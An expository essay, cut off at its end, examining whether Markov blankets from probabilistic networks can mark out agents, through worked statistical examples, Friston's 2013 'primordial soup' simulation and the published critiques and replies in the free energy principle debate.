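# Whether Markov blankets single out agents

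## What a Markov blanket is and what marking out an agent would require

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Once the state of the blanket is known, facts about one side give no further information about the other. The idea comes from the theory of probabilistic networks, where it saves computation. Since about 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have used it to say where a living thing ends and its surroundings begin, and some writers on AI safety hope to use it to define the boundaries that a powerful AI should respect. Critics answer that rocks and volumes of gas have blankets too. If so, having a blanket cannot be what distinguishes agents, which are, roughly, systems that act by themselves in pursuit of some goal. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as having a blanket and on what else an agent needs.

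### Screening off and how to measure it

Sort the variables that describe some situation into an inside, an outside and a set B between them. B is a Markov blanket when, for every value B can take,

p(in, out | B) = p(in | B) p(out | B)

The upright bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a particular inside state and a particular outside state occurring together, given B. The equation holds when this joint probability equals the product of the two separate probabilities given B, a relation statisticians call conditional independence. An equivalent form is p(in | B, out) = p(in | B), which means that the blanket *screens off* the inside from the outside, so for someone who knows B, also knowing the outside doesn't help predict the inside.

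Three bits can illustrate this. The outside is a fair coin, 0 or 1. The blanket copies the coin correctly with probability 0.9, and the inside copies the blanket correctly with probability 0.9, with no other access to the coin. Inside and outside agree when both copies are right (0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), so someone who sees only the inside can guess the coin correctly 82% of the time. If they also see that the blanket is 1, the probability that the coin is 1 is 0.9 whether the inside is 0 or 1, because an inside that differs from the blanket shows only that the second copy failed. Inside and outside are still correlated over many runs, but only through the blanket.

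Conditional mutual information puts a number on the dependence between two variables that remains once a third is known:

I(in; out | B) = Σ p(in, out, B) log [ p(in, out | B) / ( p(in | B) p(out | B) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. When the blanket equation holds, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. In the chain of bits, inside and outside share about 0.32 bits if one ignores the blanket and exactly 0 given the blanket. If a side channel sets the inside equal to the coin one time in ten, whatever the blanket's value, the conditional mutual information rises to about 0.006 bits. That is small but not zero, so B is no longer strictly a blanket.

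Continuous quantities behave the same way. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, show that for variables with a joint bell-curve distribution, the blanket appears as a zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the table of covariances. Their worked example has one variable each for outside, blanket and inside, with 2s on the diagonal, 1s between neighbours and a 0 between outside and inside. Inverting the matrix gives outside and inside a correlation of one third, even though the blanket is exact. Changing the 0 to 0.01 would be enough to remove the blanket.

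### From a tool for networks to the edge of an organism

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues recount in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (those it has arrows to) and its children's other parents. The other parents are included because two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. For example, an empty tank and a flat battery are unrelated, but if a car fails to start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. In their example network, using the blanket means that an estimate for one hidden variable needs averages over six neighbours instead of all seventeen other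 hidden variables. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, proved that, under an assumption about how independences combine, pooling the blankets of a group's members and removing the members themselves gives a blanket for the group.

None of this commits anyone to a view about where things in the world begin and end. Friston (2013) proposed such a view in *Life as we know it*. He considered many small systems that affect each other only through short-range forces. Distant systems cannot influence each other directly, so whatever lies between them should form a blanket, and he concluded that blankets are "(almost) inevitable" where forces are short-range. He gave the surface of a cell as an example. A candle flame, he said, has no blanket, because gas streams off it so fast that no pattern of interactions among its molecules lasts long enough to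 serve as one.

Friston also divided the blanket into two parts by direction of influence. External states directly influence *sensory states* but not *active states*, and internal states directly influence active states but not sensory ones. In a cell, the membrane's surface would be sensory and the protein filaments that push on it from within would be active. In an animal with a nervous system, the sense organs and muscles fill these roles. The three-bit chain has only a sensory state, because no influence runs back from the inside to the coin. This division adds direction and causation to the blanket equation, which includes neither. *As One and Many*, a 2025 paper that restates the scheme, says explicitly that a blanket's separation is statistical and need not also be causal.

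Friston and colleagues had been developing the free energy principle since at least 2006. They first argued that living things must keep their sensory states from becoming too improbable, or they would cease to exist. In 2013 Friston reversed this argument and based it on blankets, and the principle became the thesis that one can describe whatever keeps a blanket as if its inside inferred its outside. In *The markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues wrote that the mathematics lets us think of "any system that possesses a Markov blanket as some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'". The quotation marks around "agent" matter, because they concede that the formulation covers coupled pendulums, which nobody would readily call autonomous. They separate the "mere" active inference that pendulums perform from an "adaptive" kind that lets an organism modulate its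 own exchanges with its environment. A blanket is therefore enough for their thin notion of an agent, but not for their thicker notion of autonomy. The broad form of the thesis is still in use. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience* (2025) extends the appearance of inference to anything that physically exists. Bruineberg and colleagues hold that these philosophical conclusions depend on added premises, not on Pearl's mathematics.

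AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, might use a rule such as "do not break into what is inside a person's boundary". Such a rule needs a definition of the boundary, preferably one that does not first require a list of everything the person values. The post *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which distils work by the researcher Andrew Critch, proposes using Markov blankets to define it.

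### Four questions that are easy to run together

1. Does every region have a blanket? If any block of matter one cares to outline has one, having a blanket distinguishes nothing.
2. Does any region have an exact one? The equation demands a conditional mutual information of zero, and the side channel above shows how little it takes to miss. If real things only come close, somebody has to decide how close is close enough.
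3. Does having a blanket suffice for agency? One clear non-agent with a blanket would show that it does not. A blanket might still be necessary, as Kirchhoff and colleagues think it is for a cell.
4. Does a blanket pick one boundary among many? Take five bits in a row, each a noisy copy of the one before. Any of the three in the middle screens off what precedes it from what follows, and the probabilities favour none of them.

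People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A critic can consistently claim both that everything has a blanket and that nothing has an exact one, if the first claim allows for some leakage. A defender can accept both claims and still hold that every agent has a blanket of some quality.

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) starts from the premise that a thing must have a Markov blanket to exist as a thing. On that premise, blankets are far more common than agents as ordinarily counted. Friston also nearly gives up on a single boundary. He finds blankets in a solar system, a planet, a city with its commuters, one commuter's brain and the cells of that brain, and he treats no scale as privileged except the one that matters for the thing in question. This may well be right as a picture of nature, but it is awkward for a rule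 that protects *the* boundary of something, because the rule then needs some other ground for choosing the commuter over the city or the cell.

### A yardstick for agency

Judging whether a Markov blanket is enough for agency requires an account of agency that does not already include blankets. In *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents*, Baltieri and Suzuki compare several formal theories, including the free energy principle, against three requirements: individuality, goal-directedness (or normativity) and an asymmetry between the agent and its environment. They take these requirements from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde explain them with examples.

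For Barandiaran and colleagues, individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer's boundary would need another observer, and so on without end.

The asymmetry is harder to define. An agent is a source of activity, but spending energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird acts while the wind supplies nearly all the energy. Statistical influence doesn't work either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are almost the same physical event for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, meaning that the system and environment affect each other throughout, but the system sometimes changes the conditions of that interaction, as the diver does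 by pushing off with the legs. Finally, goal-directedness requires that an interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that belongs to the system. A planet's motion doesn't meet this requirement, because a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

Their verdicts on five cases show that the requirements come apart:

| Case | Individual in its own right? | Active source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? |
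|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium steering by its own metabolism | yes | yes | yes |

Only the bacterium qualifies as an agent. Baltieri and Suzuki keep the list but ask only whether a system can be described *as if* it had individuality and norms, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the system itself to produce them. The as-if test is fairer to the free energy principle, because the principle's claims are about how things appear to behave.

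The three bits have a perfect blanket but fall short of the list. Whoever describes them chooses which end counts as the inside. The blanket equation stays the same when "in" and "out" are exchanged, and so do all the probabilities in this chain, because both copying steps are equally reliable. Dividing a blanket into sensory and active states does not settle which end is the inside either, since the exchange turns each kind into the other. Nor can anything go well or badly for the bits; a wrong copy is a failure only to someone who wanted to know how the coin fell. A defender of the strong claim can reasonably object that the example is unfair, because the bits do not persist through time, have no active states and contain nothing that repairs anything. But the defender then concedes that conditional independence alone is not enough, and must still say which of these further conditions makes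 a thing with a blanket an agent.

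## A region of gas: why any block of matter has a blanket, and why exact ones are rare

A volume of gas is clearly not an agent, and it fails all three requirements of the yardstick. Yet almost any region of a gas at equilibrium has an exact Markov blanket. A chain of three noisy variables does not meet the same definition, even when the first can affect the last only through the middle one. That chain is roughly what people have in mind when they call a cell membrane a blanket.

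### Any block of a lattice will do

Take a 10 by 10 grid of sites and let each site carry a variable, such as a spin pointing up or down. Suppose the grid's energy is a sum of terms, each involving either one site or two sites that share an edge. At thermal equilibrium the probability of a configuration s depends only on its energy:

p(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z

T is the temperature in units of energy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

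Now pick a 3 by 3 block near the middle. Twelve sites share an edge with it, three on each side, and 79 sites remain. No energy term contains both a site in the block and one of the 79, so the energy splits into two parts:

E = E₁(block, ring) + E₂(ring, rest)

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the probability splits into two factors once the twelve ring values are fixed, one depending only on the block and the other only on the rest. This factorization is the blanket equation. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for any equilibrium system whose inside and outside share no energy term.

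The energy splits in the same way for any of the grid's 2¹⁰⁰ subsets (about 10³⁰), square or not, with the subset's neighbours as its blanket. Some cases are trivial, because if the subset is all the black squares of a chessboard pattern, the blanket is all the white squares and nothing is left outside. But two sites in opposite corners also count as an "inside", with their four neighbours as the blanket, although the two sites don't interact directly. Longer-range forces only make the blanket larger. If diagonal neighbours interacted too, the 3 by 3 block would need 16 sites around it instead of 12.

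This abundance is a practical problem for people who look for blankets in data. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components, even when the blankets don't move. Its method avoids the search by assuming that a few large-scale hidden variables have blanket structure and that each observed element follows just one of them. That may be a sensible way to find objects, but it selects them by requiring a compact description, because conditional independence alone leaves far too many candidates.

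### From lattice sites to gas

Gas molecules wander, so a blanket made of particular molecules would soon be scattered through the container. The variables have to describe places instead. We can divide the container into small cells and record the positions and velocities of the molecules in each cell. Molecules can then move between cells without changing the list of variables. If the cells are at least as wide as the range of the forces, only touching cells share an energy term, so a shell of cells around any chosen volume screens it off from the rest of the gas.

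This works only if the gas can exchange molecules and heat with a larger reservoir. In a sealed box with a fixed number of molecules, you could find the exact number inside the shell by subtracting the number in the shell and the number outside it from the total. The shell would then not be a blanket, even though no force reaches across it.

Describing places rather than molecules also answers Friston's objection that a candle flame's molecules don't interact for long enough to form a blanket. But the flame still isn't guaranteed a blanket, because it is far from equilibrium and so the lattice argument doesn't apply.

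Blankets are even easier to find when nothing is uncertain. For someone who already knows the value of every variable, each probability is 0 or 1, the blanket equation becomes 1 = 1 × 1, and any set of variables, even the empty set, screens off any variables from any others. So whether something is a blanket depends on the probability distribution over the states of the matter, and two people with different information about the same gas can disagree about its blankets without either being wrong. Work on the free energy principle usually uses the steady-state distribution, which gives the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state.

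### Three variables in noise

Steady states away from equilibrium are much less generous. Let e be the outside, b the candidate blanket and m the inside, each jostled by its own independent noise of variance 2 per unit time. In one version the neighbours influence each other equally in both directions:

de/dt = −2e + b + noise
db/dt = e − 2b + m + noise
dm/dt = b − 2m + noise

In another, influence runs only one way, from e to b to m:

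de/dt = −e + noise
db/dt = e − b + noise
dm/dt = b − m + noise

The coefficients on the right form a drift matrix J. The steady-state covariance matrix Σ solves JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2I = 0, where I is the identity matrix. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation in a critique discussed below.

When influence is reciprocal, J is symmetric and the inverse of Σ is −J. The entry for e and m in that inverse is 0. Da Costa and colleagues showed that, for bell-curve variables, this means b screens e from m exactly. This system is at equilibrium, so a film of it run backwards would look statistically the same.

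With one-way influence, the variances of e, b and m come out as 1, 1.5 and 1.875. The covariance is 0.5 between e and b, 0.875 between b and m, and 0.25 between e and m. The covariance of e and m given b is therefore

0.25 − (0.5 × 0.875) / 1.5 ≈ −0.042

Dividing this by the standard deviations of e and m given b yields a partial correlation of about −0.04, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.18. So b is not an exact blanket, even though e can influence m only through b in the equations.

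The remaining dependence between e and m is negative because it comes from b's past, which b's present value doesn't fully record. The present value doesn't show whether b is rising or falling, but a high e suggests that b is rising and was lower a moment ago. Since m lags behind b, m is probably still low.

Conditioning on the whole history of b removes the dependence between m and e. At any moment, m is a weighted sum of b's earlier values plus the noise that acted on m, which is independent of e. So b is a *path blanket*, which screens off m from e given b's whole history, but not a *state blanket*, which would do so given only b's value at that instant.

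The path version is not always more forgiving. In the reciprocal system, both e and m push on b, so b's movements carry information about the sum of e and m. For a given sum, a higher e means a lower m, just as the empty tank and the flat battery became related once the car failed to start. Given b's history up to the present, the standard equations for estimating hidden variables from a noisy record give e and m a correlation of about −0.05.

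| Correlation of e and m | Reciprocal influence | One-way influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring b | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Given b now | 0 | −0.04 |
| Given b's history | −0.05 | 0 |

Each system has one kind of blanket and lacks the other, so "has a Markov blanket" is incomplete until one says which kind.

The leaks are small enough that b still serves as an approximate blanket. In the one-way chain, e and m share about 0.024 bits of information ignoring b and about 0.001 bits given its present value, so conditioning on b removes roughly 95% of the dependence. Halving the strength of both influences cuts the covariance of e and m given b by a factor of twelve.

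### Influence does not guarantee screening

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that the literature defined a blanket in two ways, and a dispute followed over the difference. Friston's 2013 paper defined it by which states influence which, using sensory and active states. Later papers required that internal and external states be statistically independent, given the blanket, in the steady state. In his 2019 monograph, Friston argued that the pattern of influence implies this independence.

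Biehl and colleagues showed that a system can follow Friston's scheme of permitted influences without having an exact Markov blanket, and can have an exact blanket without following the scheme. Their examples are linear systems with one variable each for outside, sensory, active and inside. In the first, every influence the scheme permits has strength −2/3 and every forbidden one is 0. In the precision matrix they report, outside and inside still have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables, so the blanket is not exact. In the second, permitted influences have strength −1/2 and forbidden ones about −0.08, so outside and inside influence each other directly. At that value, the contributions to their partial correlation cancel, and the blanket is exact. An exact blanket can therefore surround something that its surroundings act on directly, which should worry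 anyone who wants blankets to mark where intrusion begins.

They also found that the step to inference does not follow even when both conditions hold. The theory attributes beliefs about the outside to the inside, and these can differ from the correct beliefs by any amount. They left open whether someone could repair the argument.

A counterexample shows that something can fail, not how often it does. Aguilera and colleagues took up the question of frequency for linear systems with weak influences, where they could expand the answer in powers of the influences' strength. To first order, Friston's pattern of influence does give a blanket. To second order, a leak appears, proportional to

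(sensory → outside) × (sensory → inside) + (active → outside) × (active → inside)

Each term describes a blanket variable that influences both sides. As in the one-way chain, knowing its present value doesn't cancel the effects of its past values on both. The sum is zero only if every term has a zero factor or the terms happen to cancel. For circular loops and blankets two layers thick, the sum is zero at this order, but these blankets generally fail when the influences are stronger, unless the influences are perfectly symmetric. The paper concludes that the statistical structure the principle requires exists only in a very narrow range of parameters, and that it depends on a symmetry between organism and environment that living things can't generally be expected to have.

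Their other objection would hold even if every system had a blanket. The principle describes how a system moves on average, given the state of its blanket, and they showed that this average can misrepresent how the system actually moves. In a two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a resting point, while the average motion points away from it.

The *Knitting* paper also tested two nonlinear systems. The first was a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations that behaves chaotically, coupled through one variable each. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket there by approximating the steady state with a bell curve, but they hadn't claimed that the exact system had one. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories and estimated a conditional mutual information clearly above zero, compared with almost none for uncoupled copies. The second system had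 six spins, few enough to compute the probabilities exactly, and was tested in 10,000 random configurations. The blanket was exact if the spins influenced each other symmetrically. Otherwise, the leak tended to grow with the rate of entropy production, a standard measure of distance from equilibrium.

This is a problem for a theory of life, because an organism at thermal equilibrium is dead. The authors caution that six variables are very few and that larger systems might behave differently.

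### Narrowing the claim or loosening the blanket

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to Biehl and colleagues in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accepted that influence and screening are independent, but answered that the principle applies only where both hold, and admitted that early versions had not made this explicit. They then looked for the kind of motion that produces both. In a driven system, the states can keep circulating, like water in a stirred cup, while their probabilities stay constant. Physicists call this circulation *solenoidal flow*. Friston and colleagues allow it within the group of outside and sensory states and within the group of active and inside states, but not between the two groups. For example, an eardrum may vibrate with the air, and a pacemaker in the nervous system may drive breathing.

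The reply keeps the theorem true by narrowing what it covers. Anything with this structure has a blanket, but we have to find out whether a given bacterium has the structure. The one-way chain doesn't, because its circulation links e with m even though neither acts on the other.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed with Aguilera and colleagues that missing influences don't guarantee a blanket, and worked out when they do produce one in systems with a bell-curve steady state. The condition is that a sum of products equals zero. Each product multiplies a circulation term, which links the outside to some variable, by that variable's statistical coupling to the inside. In a large system where both kinds of link are local, most circulation terms and most couplings are zero. The same variable rarely has a nonzero value for both, so the probability that the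 sum is zero approaches 1 as the system grows.

Much depends on what "local" means. In the one-way chain, the direct influences are as local as possible, yet the circulation extends from one end to the other. Short-range forces therefore don't guarantee local circulation, and Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether locality is a fair assumption depends on what one already believes about real systems.

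*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, so essentially all physical systems have them. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, relaxes the definition. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes such "soft blankets", which need not completely separate inside from outside, and a *blanket index* that measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, which has an index of 0.

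Using an index seems reasonable as physics, because it is more informative than a yes or no. But it still needs a cut-off, and if we answer the objection that the definition is too strict by giving nearly everything a blanket, we concede that it is too loose. An index could still be useful if organised things leaked less than arbitrary regions of the same material. The comparison of chemical spots with empty disks, discussed below, tests this.

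### Paths bring the gas back in

The remaining reply is to have the blanket screen paths instead of states. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, granted that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations were largely correct on the points he discussed, and conjectured that writing the principle in terms of paths would restore its explanatory power. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, define a thing's boundary using paths. They write that independent noise and the absence of direct influence between inside and outside guarantee a path blanket. The reciprocal system above meets both conditions but has no path blanket, so the guarantee needs another condition. Their subsequent division of the blanket into sensory and active paths supplies it, because inside and outside then never directly influence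 the same blanket variable.

With that division in place, path blankets are exact even away from equilibrium, but they are also easy to find. Suppose each site in the 10 by 10 grid changes under the influence of itself and its four neighbours, with its own independent noise, whether or not the grid is at equilibrium. The ring of 12 sites around the 3 by 3 block is no longer enough, because the block and the sites outside the ring both influence it directly. The blanket must also include the 16 sites that border the ring from outside. The block directly influences the inner ring but not the outer one, and the other 63 sites directly influence the outer ring but not the inner one, so the inner sites are active states and the outer sites are sensory states. If the starting values of the block and the other 63 sites are independent given those of the 28 blanket sites, the histories of these 28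 sites screen the block from the other 63. The same method works for any other block with enough room around it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa say that their "particle" may be microscopic, a planet or a person.

A criterion for agents can be both too loose, admitting non-agents, and too strict, excluding agents, when the property it tests has little to do with agency. Exact screening at an instant is easy to achieve at equilibrium, where the gas is, but hard to achieve away from equilibrium, where every living cell is. Relaxing the standard enough for the cell to pass would still admit the gas, whose boundary screens exactly even though the gas exchanges molecules and heat with its reservoir. Some condition other than how well the boundary screens must therefore distinguish the cell from the gas.

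## The simulated soup of 2013: choices made before a blanket appears

*Life as we know it*, the paper that first tied blankets to life, offers one candidate for what separates the cell from the gas. In it, Friston argued that short-range forces make blankets almost inevitable. He also simulated a "primordial soup" of particles and reported that a cluster in it formed a boundary, registered distant events and held itself together. Later writers often cite the soup as a case of a blanket emerging by itself. Whether it did depends on how much Friston had decided before he looked for one.

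### From 128 particles to a blanket

The soup contains 128 particles on a plane, each standing for something like a large molecule. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states, which follow the chaotic Lorenz equations at a speed that differs between particles. When particles are less than one unit apart, their electrochemical states respond to the average of their neighbours' states. Mechanical forces also act between them, with a strong repulsion at very short range and a weaker attraction when their electrochemical states are in step. Friction slows the particles down, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together. Friston also picked a third of the particles at random and prevented them from influencing others electrochemically. These "closed" particles still respond to their neighbours' electrochemical states and exert mechanical forces on them.

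The simulation covered 2,048 seconds in steps of 1/512 of a second, which makes about a million steps. Friston then drew up a matrix A of who affects whom, with a 1 wherever one particle had influenced another electrochemically at least once in the last 256 seconds, and a 0 elsewhere. From A he computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

The three terms identify a particle's children, its parents and its children's other parents, which are the groups in Pearl's definition. Next he scored each particle by its entry in the principal eigenvector of B, which is high for particles with many links to other high-scoring particles. He called the top eight internal and used B again to find their blanket. He classed a blanket particle as a sensory state if any external particle influenced it, and as an active state otherwise. This left 82 external particles, so the blanket must have had 38.

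On a plot, the internal particles sit close together, with the active ones around them and the sensory ones further out. Friston compared this to a cell, in which an inner skeleton supports the receptors in the membrane.

### Why the layers resemble a cell

The resemblance follows from the rule for finding blankets. If we set aside the closed particles for now, influence is always mutual, as it was between neighbouring sites in the grid. The rule therefore produces the same two layers as it did around the 3 by 3 block, with active states next to the inside and sensory states between them and everything external.

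That block is obviously not a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find it unsurprising that short-range forces among densely packed particles produce a ring around whichever particles one labels internal.

The closed particles give the active states something outside the blanket to act on. A closed particle in the outer layer is not a parent of any other particle, so the rule counts it as external, even though the active particle next to it influences it. Without the closed third, no active particle would directly influence anything outside the blanket. The same would be true if the matrix included mechanical forces, because a closed particle pushes on its neighbour as any other particle does, and so would join the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues found no reason in Friston's paper for leaving those forces out.

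Friston thought it remarkable that the closed particles all moved to the edge of the soup, and he noted that no run produced a closed internal particle. The simulated forces caused the move to the edge, but the absence of closed internal particles is partly an effect of the scoring, because a closed particle has no children and so has fewer links in B.

### What the analyst fixed in advance

| Choice | Friston's setting | What depends on it |
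|---|---|---|
| What counts as influence | Electrochemical signals within one unit, but not mechanical forces | Which particles are external, and whether active particles touch them |
| How long a contact counts | Any contact in the last 256 seconds | How many links there are, and so how large the blanket is |
| How many particles are internal | The eight highest scorers | Where the blanket lies |
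| When the soup has settled | By 2,048 seconds | Whether the matrix describes a steady state |

Friston says the soup usually settles after about 1,000 seconds. Bruineberg and colleagues call it a strong assumption that this run had reached a steady state when Friston stopped it. He also identified the blanket from the pattern of influence, without measuring whether it screens the inside from the outside. Biehl and colleagues later showed that the pattern of influence doesn't guarantee this screening.

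The choice of eight internal particles is more troubling. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the number arbitrary and points out that the method always finds exactly one entity. Friston mentions that other settings make the soup behave like a gas, whose particles only occasionally come close enough to interact, or like a crystal. The method would select eight internal particles there too, so it can't serve as a test for agents, which would have to be able to give a negative result.

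Biehl also objects that nothing links the blanket found at one moment to the blanket found at the next. Each moment has its own matrix, so it has its own top eight. If the links within one group of particles weaken while those within another strengthen, the internal set can jump from the first group to the second, and the method would still treat this as the history of a single thing. Following a fixed list of particles, as Friston did in his last test, avoids the jump, but it doesn't work for a living cell, which keeps replacing its molecules.

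### Two tests of the cluster

Friston then tested whether the cluster's internal particles carried information about the external ones. He summarised the internal particles' electrochemical activity over 512 seconds as 32 patterns and used them to predict how each external particle moved. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than any in the reversed data, and the most predictable was the one farthest away.

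This is reasonable evidence that inside and outside depend on each other, although Friston calculates the odds against chance as if the 82 particles were independent, when they affect one another. But dependence between inside and outside is common among things that oscillate and affect each other. Friston compares it to Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through the beams they hung from. He leaves open whether the internal states predict the external events or help cause them. He also reports no comparison with eight particles from elsewhere in the soup, so we can't tell whether the chosen eight were better predictors than any others.

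In the other test, he stopped either the active, the sensory or the internal particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically, and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. The intact cluster kept its shape, while each of the damaged ones fell apart. Friston took this as a sign of *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself. But the particles attract each other only when their electrochemical states are in step, so blocking the signals also weakens the force that holds the cluster together. The test does show that the cluster's cohesion depends on its internal signals, which isn't true of an arbitrary region of gas. It doesn't show repair, because the particles never mend or replace one another.

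The simulation shows that simple short-range rules can produce a cohesive cluster, and that an analyst can sort the particles around it into Friston's four kinds of state. But the connectivity score, not the blanket, singled out the cluster, and the blanket came afterwards. In an earlier version of their paper, Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with a small network. Treating one node as internal gives a different blanket from treating its neighbour as internal, and nothing in the network favours either choice.

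Friston already asked in 2013 what was special about the blankets of living things. He conjectured that they have the lowest entropy, meaning their states are the least spread out, but he saw that this couldn't be the whole answer, because a petrified stone also has low entropy.

In a 2020 follow-up, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, the simulated subsystems start with "beliefs" about how they and other subsystems influence each other, and these beliefs describe a place in a blanket. The subsystems then arrange themselves to match, first into clusters and then into clusters of clusters. This is a more interesting model of development, because the parts help form the boundary. But it can't show that blankets arise unprompted, because the modeller supplies the blanket as the target.

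### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues think the soup encouraged a wider confusion, and they propose two terms to clear it up. A *Pearl blanket* belongs to a model. It shows which of the model's variables can be ignored, and it doesn't imply a physical boundary. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains. The soup example involves a possible real soup, a simulation of it and a matrix that simplifies the simulation. Friston found his blanket in the matrix and then described the soup as having it. Bruineberg and colleagues call this reification, treating an abstraction as a concrete thing.

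Their example of how easily this happens is a 2019 paper by Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues. Ramstead's group describes its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as claims about what exists, and says that blankets result from a system's own dynamics. Later in the paper, they write of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". If researchers can place a blanket where it suits their question, the dynamics alone haven't determined where it goes.

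More fundamentally, conditional independence is relative to a model. Whether B screens off the inside depends on which variables the model includes, and researchers choose those to suit their data and their question. Brain scans, for example, average over many neurons, so a model built from scans can't contain the links between single cells. Researchers usually pick the model that explains the data most economically, and other data may be better explained by a model with different blankets. The level of detail matters too. If sensory states are the last causes before the inside, a finer description will usually reveal a closer cause. Some of the results are odd, such as an example in which a doctor's reflex hammer ends up in the patient's blanket.

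A blanket can depend on modelling choices and still represent something real, just as a map's contour lines depend on the interval the mapmaker chose but still show where the mountain is steep. Bruineberg and colleagues allow for such a view, on which blankets in the right model represent real boundaries. But its defenders must first explain why that model is the right one, and once they have, it is unclear what the blanket adds. A more literal view is that the world is a network of nested blankets. That is a possible metaphysics, but it has to be assumed, because the mathematics could not establish it. The most modest view is that blankets are only useful tools, which is harmless but does little to settle where agents begin and end.

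This leads to their dilemma. The formalism alone is innocuous and settles nothing about the boundaries of minds or organisms. Adding premises may let it settle a good deal, but those premises may then account for everything interesting in the result. The soup is a good example, because the premise that the eight most connected particles form the inside did more to locate the boundary than the rule for finding blankets.

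### The replies

The paper appeared with 35 commentaries. Friston and colleagues reject the distinction, saying that both kinds are just Markov blankets. They are right about the mathematics, because the blanket equation is the same whether its probabilities describe a researcher's uncertainty or the long-run behaviour of a physical system. But the equation doesn't establish whether its variables correspond to the parts of a real thing, which was the question. Friston and colleagues have also conceded much of the criticism. In a 2021 paper on blankets in the brain, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, they disclaim any unique way of dividing a system and note that choosing different internal states gives a different division.

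Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but think it is too sharp. A researcher can begin with a blanket as a tool and then refine the model, for instance by adding the processes through which a cell produces its own membrane, and so gradually make more specific claims about real mechanisms. In their view these additions are often part of the explanation, and the blanket is still useful because it specifies which parts of the model concern the boundary. This is a fair description of how good models develop, and it makes the dilemma look less severe. But on their account it is the added biology that moves a model towards realism, which is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues were saying.

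Other commentators were more pessimistic. *There is no “inference within a model”* criticizes the project of treating one part of a model as an agent that infers the rest, which the soup was meant to illustrate. It argues that the project cannot work if blankets are only tools, and that neither kind of blanket can settle whether minds extend beyond the body.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) draws a more constructive lesson from the same flexibility. To learn from its actions, an agent has to distinguish the changes it caused from those it only observed, which requires a representation of its own boundary. The commentary concludes that the blanket is in the eye of the beholder. If the beholder is the agent itself, this would stop the regress that worried Barandiaran and colleagues, in which every observer's boundary needs another observer. But a bacterium, which Barandiaran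 and colleagues count as an agent, would have this sort of boundary only if it represents itself in some way, and nothing suggests that the eight particles do.

A further reply is that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary, and that relying on auxiliary assumptions doesn't make a boundary arbitrary or unreal. This seems right for nested things. A cell is inside an animal and both have real edges, so a theory that recognised only one would be worse. But the choice in the soup was between eight internal particles and seven or nine, or between these eight and another eight nearby, and these groups aren't different levels of organisation. Someone who accepts many real boundaries still needs a reason to count one of these groups and not the others, such as a measurable difference between them that doesn't depend on which group the analyst labelled "internal".

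## Chemical spots and empty disks: a measured comparison

The soup did not settle whether a region that holds itself together screens differently from one drawn arbitrarily. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) measured this in a simulation of chemical spots that grow, divide and disappear, then repeated the measurement on disks of the same size in the gaps between the spots.

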